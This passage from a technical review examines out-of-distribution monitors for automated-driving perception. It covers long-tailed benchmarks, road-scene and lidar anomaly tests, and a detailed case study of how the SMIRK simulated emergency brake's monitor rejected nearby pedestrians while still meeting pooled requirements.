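|---|---|---|---|
| Close range | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All other distances | 9,800 | 380 | 3.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

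The monitor rejects most close-range objects but still meets its 5% target. Close-range objects are scarce, so accepting more of the objects farther away easily offsets the extra rejections.

AUROC also hides the problem. Suppose close-range objects make up 2% of the known objects in the test set, and an unknown object scores higher than an ordinary known object 95% of the time but higher than a close-range one only 20% of the time. The AUROC for the whole test set is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.935. Without the close-range objects it would be 0.95, and a developer could easily overlook the difference.

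### Thresholds for each class or distance band

A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each distance band, so that the monitor rejects 5% of known objects in each. This equalises the false rejection rate across bands, but a threshold that accepts close-range pedestrians may also accept many unknown objects, as in the earlier rubbish bin example. That trade-off may be acceptable for an emergency brake at 4 m.

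Separate thresholds for each class are harder to use because the monitor has to rely on the detector's label, which may be wrong. If the detector labels a child as an adult, the monitor applies the adult threshold and may reject the detection. A lenient threshold for a rare class also makes it easier for unknown objects to pass if the detector assigns them to that class. Distance is safer in this respect because radar or lidar can measure it without classifying the object. But if the threshold changes suddenly between distance bands, a detection can appear and disappear as a pedestrian crosses the boundary, so a gradual change would work better.

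Each threshold needs its own test data. One cautious method sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* known objects. The chance that this threshold accepts less than 95% of future objects is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so a developer needs 59 independent objects to be 95% confident of accepting at least 95%. Accepting at least 99% with the same confidence requires 299. These objects must be absent from the training data.

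DrivIng's twelve classes, four distance bands and three times of day make 144 groups, which would need 8,496 suitable objects in total. DrivIng has more tracks than that, but most of them are cars and only five show wheelchair or mobility-aid users. A developer could combine groups with similar scores to reduce the number of thresholds, but would need some examples from each group to check that the scores are similar.

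### Tests on long-tailed image sets

Wang and colleagues measured how much skewed training data harms existing detection methods. They trained six methods on CIFAR10, which has equal class counts, and again on CIFAR10-LT, where the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. They then tested each model on six sets of unknown images. The table shows results for four of the six methods. "Known images rejected" is the share of known images that a method wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown images.

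| Method | AUROC, equal to skewed | Known images rejected, equal to skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.86 to 0.72 | 53% to 66% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 to 0.90 | 15% to 35% |
| Energy with outliers | 0.97 to 0.89 | 15% to 41% |
| NTOM, which adds an outlier class | 0.97 to 0.93 | 15% to 29% |

All six methods did worse with CIFAR10-LT as the training set than with CIFAR10. But CIFAR10-LT has about 12,400 training images and CIFAR10 has 50,000, so the two sets differ in size as well as class proportions. A balanced set of 12,400 images would have separated the two effects. The plots of overlapping features support the view that rare classes account for much of the decline.

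When Wang and colleagues added logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequency, to outlier exposure, AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell slightly, from 0.899 to 0.895. Their own method adds a loss that pushes the features of rare classes, but not common ones, away from those of outliers. In repeated runs the gains were small, with AUROC rising from 0.898 to 0.910 and the share of known images rejected falling from 34.7% to 33.4%.

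Later methods try to give the model more varied examples of rare classes or outliers. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) pastes rare-class images onto outlier backgrounds so that the model has to rely on the object itself, and it uses several outlier classes instead of one. *VMF-GOS* (2026) synthesises virtual outliers, as its full title indicates.

In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) start with a network already trained on another large image collection and adjust its internal averages and variances to the new data. They then link each image to its nearest neighbours and train a second network that combines each image's features with those of its neighbours, so that information from similar images can supplement a rare image's own features.

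Most of the benefit depends on pre-training. When Udayangani and colleagues added the second network to a model trained only on CIFAR10-LT, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.84. When they added it to the pre-trained model, AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.96, and adjusting the averages and variances raised it to 0.97. The method would need changes for use in a car. In the tests, it linked many separate images, but a car's consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a misleading view might have only similar misleading views as neighbours.

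*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* trains one network with separate losses for rare and common classes. One loss pulls members of each rare class together and pushes them away from outliers, and the other pushes outliers away from common classes. The method varies the strength of this pulling and pushing with class size and training time. It also sorts the outliers by whether they resemble rare classes, common classes or neither. The first three quarters of training use a mixture of all three groups, and the rest uses only outliers that resemble neither. On CIFAR100-LT, the complete method reached an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.739 for an outlier class alone.

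The next table compares the two 2025 methods with simpler ones on CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. Each cell gives AUROC followed by the share of known images rejected.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.90, 35% | 0.73, 69% | 0.66, 88% |
| Softmax confidence with pre-training | 0.94, 23% | 0.79, 59% | 0.72, 85% |
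| Links between images | 0.97, 11% | 0.85, 50% | 0.75, 82% |
| Refined separate class learning | 0.93, 28% | 0.76, 63% | 0.79, 73% |

The first three rows come from Udayangani and colleagues. They define the rejection measure the other way round, but their figures for earlier methods match those of Wang and colleagues, so all rows are assumed to use the same definition. The last row comes from separate experiments with no comparable pre-training and, for the CIFAR tests, a different set of outliers, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better. Pre-training with plain softmax confidence matches or beats refined separate class learning on both CIFAR sets, so training on a broader range of images may help as much as a more elaborate loss.

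Even the best result on ImageNet-LT is far from good enough to control a car's brakes, because the monitor would reject 73% of known images to catch 95% of unknown ones. The threshold is also easier to set in a benchmark than on a road. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* sets a single threshold from the unknown test images, but a car developer can't collect scores in advance from every unknown object the car may meet.

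Most of these methods have been compared only on general photographs, which have one label each and no record of the distance to the object. *MARVEL* covers retinal, skin and tissue images. It combines three classifiers, each suited to a different part of the class distribution, with a separate network that only distinguishes known from unknown images. None of these tests includes road scenes with many objects at different distances, and most of their averages don't show how often the monitor rejects members of each rare class.

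Some unknown images in these benchmarks are also much harder to detect than others. On CIFAR10-LT, the method that links images rejected 0.7% of known images when the unknown ones were photographs of house numbers, and 35% when they came from CIFAR100, which shows animals, vehicles and everyday objects. The 35% figure is probably the better guide for driving, where unknown objects such as upright rubbish bins can closely resemble known ones.

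## Tests of out-of-distribution detection on road scenes

Researchers test monitors on road scenes, rather than single-label photographs, by adding an unfamiliar object to the scene and scoring the monitor on each pixel, laser point or object. In most of these tests, OOD means a new class.

### How researchers build the tests

Most camera tests start with Cityscapes, a set of street images mainly from German cities, with labels for 19 classes. Researchers use it to train a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They then run the network on scenes containing an object outside those classes, such as a crate on the road. The monitor should give the crate's pixels higher unfamiliarity scores than the rest of the scene.

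One part of the Fishyscapes benchmark consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted into them. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, argued that the pasted objects had the wrong scale and hard edges, so a monitor might react to the editing instead of the object. Another part, Lost & Found, has photographs of real objects on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan also uses real photographs. Its AnomalyTrack has large unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and its ObstacleTrack has small obstacles on the road.

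Angus and colleagues used Indian street scenes, with auto-rickshaws as the unknown class. The monitor also gave higher out-of-distribution scores to familiar classes, because Indian roads and buildings look different from German ones. The researchers therefore counted only cars as known objects and ignored the other familiar classes. This made the test a cleaner measure of how well the monitor detects new classes, but it removed many false rejections from the results.

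They also found high scores along the edges between classes, in shadows and on distant parts of the road, but a flooded road got a low score because the network confidently labelled it as road. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, also warns that scoring each pixel separately produces many false alarms at object boundaries.

### Scores by pixel and by object

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods on these benchmarks, and the table gives the best result for each measure. Average precision treats unknown pixels as the positives. "Known pixels flagged" is the share of known pixels that the monitor wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels. For the measure in the last column, the software must outline each unknown object separately.

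| Test | Average precision by pixel | Known pixels flagged | Average precision by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted objects) | 99.6% | 0.004% | not reported |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 89.1% | 1.1% | 32.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan ObstacleTrack | 95.5% | 0.04% | 41.7% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan AnomalyTrack | 96.3% | 2.0% | 17.7% |

The pixel scores for Fishyscapes come from its small validation sets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.0% on Lost & Found, the highest score among the methods it compares. Whether a method scores best therefore depends on which other methods and images the researchers chose.

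Pixel scores are much higher than object scores partly because large objects count for more in pixel scores. Suppose a test contains one unknown object of 100 by 100 pixels and 100 unknown objects of 10 by 10 pixels. A monitor that finds only the large one catches half of the unknown pixels but misses 100 of the 101 objects. The object score also falls when the software merges neighbouring objects or draws their outlines badly. Loosening the outline requirement to an overlap of 0.5 raises the best object score on ObstacleTrack from 41.7% to 66.7%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives a similar figure for the older method Mask2Anomaly on the same track, an F1 score of 69.8%. F1 combines precision and recall for whole objects.

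Many of the best results in the table come from SAFe, Delić and colleagues' method. It takes features from a large network trained on unlabeled images and estimates how likely those features are under the known classes. A second large model divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each one. This takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 m.

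### Lidar tests

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how researchers running early lidar tests usually reused ordinary driving datasets and treated rare or excluded classes as unknown. A monitor could therefore score better by rejecting objects that a car has to handle, including rare road users.

The STU benchmark instead contains laser scans of realistic road hazards, with labels for individual points and whole objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a point-level average precision of 61.3% on the STU test set, more than ten times the previous best. In one example, an ordinary network labels an armchair in the road as road surface, while the paper's monitor flags it.

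They argue that older scores work badly on rare classes because the number of laser points per class can differ by several orders of magnitude. Their method multiplies an existing score by a weight that the network learns from the usual pattern of its class outputs. They also train on artificial obstacles made by raising patches of road surface in recorded scans. The 61.3% reflects all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the correction for rare classes contributed.

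### Rejecting uncertain pixels

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested detection under new conditions instead of on new classes. They ran three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on images from Cityscapes, KITTI-360, Audi's A2D2 and BDD100K. A monitor rejected a pixel if the network's outputs for it were too far, in Mahalanobis distance, from the typical outputs for the predicted class.

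They defined risk as 1 minus the intersection over union of the accepted predictions, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that still had a prediction. Their example safety requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. DeepLab appears twice in the table because they tested it with a small feature extractor, MobileNet, and a larger one, ResNet.

| Test images | Risk before rejection, DeepLab-ResNet | Coverage at 15% risk, PSPNet | DeepLab-MobileNet | DeepLab-ResNet |
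|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 19% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 25% | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 31% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Rejecting pixels to reduce risk works well on images similar to the training data. DeepLab-ResNet reduced its risk from 19% to 15% on Cityscapes by rejecting 1.3% of the pixels, and from 25% to 15% on KITTI-360 by rejecting 6.5%. On the American images, it had to reject almost every pixel to reach 15%, and keeping half of them would mean accepting a risk of 28.6%. PSPNet had the lowest risk on Cityscapes but kept almost no pixels on A2D2, so a developer who compared the networks only on Cityscapes could easily choose the wrong one.

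These are best-case results, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, which a moving car couldn't do. In some tests, a stricter threshold even raised PSPNet's risk, since the monitor removed correct predictions and kept wrong ones. Some of the decline also comes from differences between the datasets, since A2D2 divides some classes more finely and some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead.

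Pixel coverage is also a poor measure of whether the monitor accepts people. With the camera from the earlier distance examples, a pedestrian 10 m away covers about 7,000 pixels. A Cityscapes image has 2.1 million pixels, so the 1.3% rejected at 98.7% coverage is about 28,000 pixels, enough for four such pedestrians. The monitor could therefore reach that coverage while rejecting all four. Its reference data may add to the problem, because Henriksson and colleagues calculated the typical outputs only from training pixels that the network had classified correctly. A wheelchair user whom the network mislabelled in training would add nothing to the reference for people.

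### Unknown objects at different distances

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) splits its results by distance. The Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) data set has 20 real videos in which a camera approaches objects such as bags, balls and umbrellas from 20 m away. The CARLA-WildLife (CWL) data set has 26 simulated videos with objects such as dogs, canoes and traffic cones.

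Maag and colleagues' monitor flags pixels where the segmentation network's class prediction is uncertain. A second, simpler classifier then filters out flagged regions that look like false alarms. They trained this classifier once on other videos from the same dataset and once on the other dataset. The table gives pixel-level average precision and object-level F1.

| Distance | SOS, by pixel | SOS F1, filter trained on SOS | SOS F1, filter trained on CWL | CWL, by pixel | CWL F1, filter trained on CWL | CWL F1, filter trained on SOS |
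|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 m | 82.5% | 49.2% | 23.6% | 54.6% | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| 4–8 m | 57.4% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 71.1% | 50.6% | 46.6% |
| 8–12 m | 45.8% | 40.8% | 39.9% | 55.6% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| 12–16 m | 31.6% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 38.7% | 40.6% | 37.1% |
| 16–20 m | 24.3% | 29.5% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% | 30.7% |
| 20–40 m | – | – | – | 22.2% | 36.8% | 30.7% |
| 40–65 m | – | – | – | 1.7% | 11.7% | 10.3% |

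Results generally improve as the object gets nearer, but in the last 4 m, F1 on CWL falls from about 50% to 8% or 14%, depending on the filter. Maag and colleagues attribute the drop to objects being partly hidden when they are very close.

On SOS, the pixel-level score keeps rising up to the nearest distance band, partly because closer objects fill more of the image. An object covers 25 times as many pixels at 4 m as at 20 m, and average precision tends to rise with the proportion of unknown pixels. The share of known pixels flagged as unknown doesn't depend on that proportion, and it worsened from 0.8% to 1.5% in the nearest band.

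The results from the two filters also suggest that hidden parts aren't the whole explanation. On the nearest SOS objects, F1 was 49.2% with one filter and 23.6% with the other, although the images and unfamiliarity scores were the same and only the filter's training data differed. In both datasets, the filter trained on SOS did better within 4 m. The reason is unclear because SOS and CWL differ in much more than their close-range examples, and F1 combines missed objects with false alarms. SOS also contains only 26 tracked objects, so its nearest band has at most 26 independent examples.

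Detection depended on the type of object as well as its distance. On SOS, average precision was 87% for umbrellas and 0.5% for a crutch, and flat or narrow objects were generally detected poorly. Over a whole video, however, the monitor found most objects at some point. The software tracked 23 of the 26 SOS objects and 54 of the 62 CWL objects in at least a fifth of their frames.

### Judging objects by their position

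A planner may not need to know what an object is if it knows that the object is in the way. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced class names with two labels, harmful and harmless. They define a danger zone about one lane wide in front of the car. Its length is

length = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance,

with the speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s, the zone is 20 m long plus the safe distance, and it turns with the steering angle. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The detector receives camera images, lidar points, speed and steering angle, and it has to learn the rule from labelled examples.

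Taha and colleagues trained it in the CARLA simulator and tested it with eleven types of object missing from the training data, including barrels, hay bales and cardboard boxes.

| Objects | Mean average precision, harmful | Mean average precision, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data, known types only | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unseen types, counting only wrong labels as false detections | 0.71 | 0.73 |
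| Unseen types, also counting boxes where there was no labelled object | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The detector found many objects of types it had never seen. Its most common labelling error was calling an object harmful one or two frames too early, which is fairly safe. The low figure of 0.35 comes mostly from boxes that the detector put on parts of the background and labelled harmless.

The new labels may not have caused this success. Ordinary software could apply the danger-zone rule to any detected box, so the difficult part is finding the box. A fair comparison would train the same detector with a single class called "object" and apply the rule afterwards, but Taha and colleagues don't report one. The rule also doesn't account for the object's movement, so a child running towards the lane counts as harmless until she enters the zone.

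Changing the labels doesn't remove the shortage of examples either. Of the 226,603 labelled objects in the training data, 12,621 are harmful, and only 940 of those are pedestrians. The results don't list pedestrians separately, even though these are the harmful objects that matter most.

### Why a high AUROC can hide rejected road users

Most of these tests measure how well a monitor finds unknown objects, and they pool all known pixels together. A small group within the known data can lower AUROC by no more than its share of that data, as with the close-range objects in the previous section. Scoring by pixel makes that share far smaller.

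Suppose a test has 1,000 images of two million pixels each and ten wheelchair users, who each cover 7,000 pixels. Together they make up 0.0035% of the pixels. If the monitor rejects all ten, an AUROC of 0.99 falls to 0.98997. If the monitor makes no other mistakes, it flags 0.0035% of the known pixels, slightly better than the best result in the first table. Average precision falls further because unknown pixels are scarce too. If unknown pixels make up 0.2% of the images, as in SOS, average precision falls from 100% to about 93%, but you couldn't tell from the lower score that wheelchair users were the cause.

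Some tests can't detect this error. In SOS, the road is the only known class and the scoring ignores the 76.5% of pixels outside it, so a monitor could flag every pedestrian on the pavement without lowering its score.

ISSU, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to measuring the harm because it labels known classes as well as unknown objects, so researchers can calculate the intersection over union for each known class before and after the monitor removes the pixels it flags. Averaging these scores over classes gives a small class as much weight as the road. Delić and colleagues report these results for SAFe and an older method, RbA, on ISSU's still images, at a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels.

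| Method and training data | Known pixels flagged | Average for known classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, trained on ISSU | 3.9% | 72.9% | 67.8% |
| RbA, trained on Cityscapes | 80.7% | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| SAFe, trained on ISSU | 17.7% | 64.5% | 23.7% |
| SAFe, trained on Cityscapes | 16.9% | 52.7% | 24.5% |

On the same test images, RbA wrongly flags about twenty times as many known pixels when it is trained on Cityscapes. This is strong evidence that false rejections depend on the training data, but the two training sets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class proportions.

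SAFe trained on ISSU flags only 17.7% of known pixels, but its average for known classes falls by almost two thirds. If it had flagged 17.7% of every class, the average would have fallen only to about 55%, so most of the loss must come from classes that cover few pixels. One likely reason is that SAFe suppresses high scores on road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, so its remaining false alarms are on everything else, including people and vehicles. Its score also weights each class by its share of the training data, which makes rare classes look less familiar. It learns only from image patches at least 16 pixels wide in which one label covers more than 90% of the area, so a distant pedestrian less than 14 pixels wide adds nothing to its training.

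Delić and colleagues don't report which classes lost most, so their figures can't show how often SAFe rejects pedestrians or cyclists. *DriveOSS* (2026), a new 3D benchmark, also keeps the labels of known classes, so researchers could report rejections for each class. Its unknown objects include shopping trolleys and mobile bins, which nuScenes treats as a known class. A developer would therefore have to change the list of unknown objects to match the car's ODD before using the benchmark to count false rejections.

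## The SMIRK emergency brake: a monitor that failed at close range

Benchmarks rarely show how often a monitor rejects people, but Borg and colleagues published enough test results to count those rejections for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake from the opening example. SMIRK's monitor is meant to reject new classes of object, such as cones. It worked so badly on nearby objects that the team switched it off within 10 m of the car. In the final tests it removed almost all the false detections, but it also rejected pedestrians in 2,762 images where the object detector had found them.

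### From radar signal to brake command

SMIRK assists a driver on country roads. Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small, covering a single-lane asphalt road through open fields in clear daylight, with the car driving at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the software, warns against using it in a real vehicle.

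The process starts when the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. For a stationary object, that is 78 m away at 70 km/h and 11 m away at 10 km/h. The object detector, a small version of YOLOv5 trained only on pedestrians, reports a pedestrian if its confidence is at least 0.448. Borg and colleagues chose that threshold to allow about one false detection per thousand validation images.

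SMIRK's developers first gave the monitor's autoencoder the whole image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone fills so little of the image that it barely changed the average reconstruction error, so they cropped the image to the detected object. They tried three ways of giving every crop the same shape, and stretching each one to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The autoencoder compresses the crop to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original, and the monitor rejects it if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.

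That threshold rejected roughly as many validation images as there were images of unknown objects, which were all cylinders. If cylinders made up the same share of the validation images as of the whole development set, the validation set had only about 64 cylinder images.

SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". After the monitor rejects an object once, the software ignores it for the rest of the encounter. This makes it easier to exclude a cone, because the monitor has to catch it only once, but the rule is dangerous when the object is a person. A wrong rejection in one frame then prevents the car from braking at all, when it might otherwise have delayed braking by only a tenth of a second, until the next frame.

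### Eight pedestrians and five shapes

The simulator's catalogue has eight suitable human figures, and Borg and colleagues divided them among three data sets.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development (training and validation) | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
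| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Each figure went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, while each shape went through 20. The car stood still and its camera took ten images a second. Engineers who had not worked on the models ran the verification tests. Because no figure appears in more than one set, the tests show how the models handle people missing from the training data. This split also left the training data with no children and no construction workers.

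A simulated road contains only the objects that a script puts there. The detector needed images of cylinders in training to learn that simple shapes aren't pedestrians, and these images made up 0.23% of the development data. It still classified some cones, spheres and pyramids as pedestrians, so SMIRK needed the monitor to reject them. Real recordings would contain a much wider variety of things that aren't people.

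### Switching the monitor off below 10 m

During development, Borg and colleagues plotted the reconstruction errors of the validation images for all distances, and again for objects beyond 10, 20 and 30 m. With all distances included, the monitor couldn't reliably separate pedestrians from cylinders. Separation improved as they left out nearer objects and was very good beyond 30 m. They chose a 10 m cutoff as a compromise between accuracy and keeping the monitor available.

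The pedestrians in these plots were the same three figures as in the training data, so unfamiliar clothing can't explain the failure at close range.

SMIRK has no OOD check within 10 m. If the object detector mistakes a cone for a pedestrian at that range, the car brakes unless a simple rule, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air, excludes the detection. The gap is limited, because an object first comes within four seconds of a collision at less than 10 m only if it and the car are closing at under 9 km/h, or if it moves into the car's path late. Needless braking at walking pace is fairly harmless, but braking at 70 km/h for something that blows across the road could cause a crash.

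The restriction only partly protects the pedestrian in the opening example. The finished system would not apply the monitor to her at 4 m. But a car driving at 10 km/h comes within four seconds of reaching her at 11 m, so the monitor processes about four frames before it switches off. If it rejects her in the first frame, the rejection is permanent, and the car still won't brake at 4 m.

### Where the extra misses occurred

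The verification data contain 202,712 images with a pedestrian and 6,172 without. Within 80 m, the object detector alone made 330 false detections. Adding the monitor reduced them to 23 and removed every detection of a basic shape. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972.

| Verification images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor | Added |
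|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer than 50 m | 165 | 2,927 | 2,762 |
| 50 to 80 m | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Adult men, all distances | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Adult women, all distances | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Children, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

All the extra misses were of pedestrians nearer than 50 m. One of the paper's tables gives 2,972 misses for that range instead of 2,927, apparently repeating the figure for 80 m. The lower number must be right, because 87,012 of the images show a pedestrian within 50 m and SMIRK found 84,085 of them.

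Adult men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, or 92%. Borg and colleagues don't report this breakdown, which comes from subtracting rows of their tables. When they discuss SMIRK's weaknesses, they instead mention children and pedestrians at the edge of the image. The only adult man in the verification set appears to be the construction worker.

All three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 of the images within 50 m. On that estimate, the monitor rejected the construction worker in about 9% of his close images, the child in 0.7% and the woman in 0.04%. (Another table gives 4,174 misses for children with the monitor, but only 4,329 makes the three groups add up to 2,762.)

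The road worker's absence from the training data can't fully explain the rejections, because the child was absent too. His clothes may have mattered more. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so if he wears a high-visibility jacket, as road workers usually do, the autoencoder had never learned to reconstruct one. Beyond 50 m he covers few pixels, so such details would mostly disappear. The tables can't confirm this explanation, but the rejections clearly depended on both the pedestrian and the distance.

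The internal test showed almost no sign of the problem. Its two figures wore clothes similar to those in the training data, and the monitor added only 21 misses in 135,139 images of pedestrians. Based on this test alone, a team would have concluded that the monitor removed false detections and almost no correct ones.

### How SMIRK met its requirements

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its performance requirements. The table shows the four that concern detection errors.

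| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector failed the third requirement without the monitor, so SMIRK needed the monitor to pass. But the second requirement pools all pedestrians. The miss rate for the construction worker within 50 m was about 9%, so SMIRK would have failed a 7% limit for him alone. This matters because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

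The limit for the fourth requirement is inconsistent. The original wording requires that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences failed, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Without the monitor, it would meet both.

That result also shows that the misses were clustered. If they had been spread randomly across the images, only about 0.4% of the sequences would have contained two or more. The 2,762 extra misses therefore come from far fewer separate encounters, and a pedestrian rejected in one frame was likely to be rejected in neighbouring frames.

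The safety case accepts such rejections because SMIRK then leaves braking to the driver, who has to be attentive.

### Why the driving tests passed

The complete system also had to brake in simulated encounters. Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction, distance and starting side, as well as the car's speed, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. They used pairwise testing, which selects a small set of scenarios so that every pair of options occurs together at least once. For example, at least one scenario had to combine "child" with "far away". This reduced the pedestrian combinations to 25 scenarios and the 324 combinations for the basic shapes to 13.

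SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 m ahead ran towards a car driving at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed the car before it hit her. In the second, the pedestrian was 15 m ahead, and braking slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. SMIRK never braked for a basic shape. Repeating the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in each numerical setting gave equally good results.

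These tests were too few and too coarse to reveal the monitor's weakness. The nearest distance category was "less than 25 m", so no scenario had to start within 10 m. The construction worker appeared in only four scenarios. Even if SMIRK had a 10% chance of rejecting him in each run, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no rejections in four runs.

The shapes may also have been easier to exclude than real objects, because all the pedestrians shared one human radar signature and all the shapes shared a simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

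### Why the data checks passed

The data requirements called for images of crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m. They set no minimum number of images for any distance band and did not mention distances below 10 m. The ODD has no such lower limit, and under another requirement SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their size in the image. The automated checks and plots confirmed that the data covered 10 to 100 m, so it passed.

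Wider distance bands would also have hidden the shortage of pedestrians within 10 m. In the verification set, 43% of the pedestrian images show someone within 50 m, and the share should be similar in the training set, because its figures went through the same scenarios. A rule requiring, say, a third of the images to show someone within 50 m would have been met, however few showed someone within 10 m.

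The scripts produced fewer images of pedestrians at close range, even though they ran the same number of crossing scenarios from each starting distance (10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 m ahead). The camera has a 45° view, which covers a strip about 8 m wide at 10 m and 83 m wide at 100 m. A pedestrian who started 10 m ahead and 5 m from the edge of the road was therefore outside the picture at first, while one who started 50 m ahead was in it from the beginning. Pedestrians who walked parallel to the road never came nearer than 10 m, so only those who crossed diagonally towards the car could come closer than that.

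In SMIRK, the car stood still and the developers chose where people walked, so they could have produced more close images by changing a few numbers in a script. Borg and colleagues call the shortage of close images reasonable for a system limited to country roads, which would be a good explanation if the images had been recorded from a moving car.

The balance requirements covered gender and age. Borg and colleagues compared the data with Swedish statistics on pedestrians killed by vehicles and deliberately included a larger share of women.

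| Group | Pedestrian deaths in Sweden | All SMIRK data | Development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 57% | 50% | 67% |
| Adult women | 31% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Children (in Sweden, up to age 19) | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |

The last column follows from the three figures in the development set, assuming each contributed about the same number of images. The comparison with Sweden used all eight figures together, so it passed even though the models had been trained on no images of children. It also could not show the share of construction workers, because it counted them as men.

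### Was a shortage of close images the cause?

Borg and colleagues attribute the failure below 10 m to limited training data, since the vast majority of their images show pedestrians farther away. This is plausible because, as the earlier two-pattern example showed, an autoencoder with limited capacity can drop a pattern that occurs in only a small share of the images. But they report no experiment in which they added close images and retrained the autoencoder. Henriksson, who designed the monitor, doesn't mention one either when he summarises the project in his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023).

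The monitor may also have failed at close range because crops of nearby pedestrians contain more detail. Judging by the compression figures, the autoencoder takes in about 30,700 numbers, or roughly 10,000 colour pixels. With SMIRK's camera, a pedestrian covers about 110 pixels at 80 m, 7,000 at 10 m and 28,000 at 5 m. The software has to enlarge a distant pedestrian greatly to fill the crop, which gives a smooth, blurred picture that is easy to reconstruct. A close pedestrian fills the crop with folds, edges and facial features, which are harder to reconstruct. The reconstruction error could therefore rise at close range even if the training data had equal numbers of images at every distance. A cylinder looks fairly plain at any distance, so it would become harder to tell from a person as both come nearer.

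Cropping at the edge of the image may also contribute. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, a pedestrian's feet are out of view at distances under 5.6 m. At 4 m, only the upper three quarters of an adult are visible, and the software stretches this part to the proportions of a whole person.

The verification results include a slice of 1,031 images in which the box around the pedestrian touches the edge of the picture. The object detector missed 165 of these pedestrians (16%), and the monitor raised the number of misses to 226. The detector's total number of misses within 50 m is also 165, so nearly all the nearby pedestrians it missed were probably cut off by the edge of the picture.

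Those 61 images are a small part of the 2,762 extra misses, so cropping can't explain most of the rejections of the construction worker. But in the internal test, 16 of the 21 extra misses were in images of this kind, so cropping may have been the main trigger for people in familiar clothes. These figures give little information about the first 10 m, because the monitor was presumably already switched off there during the final tests.

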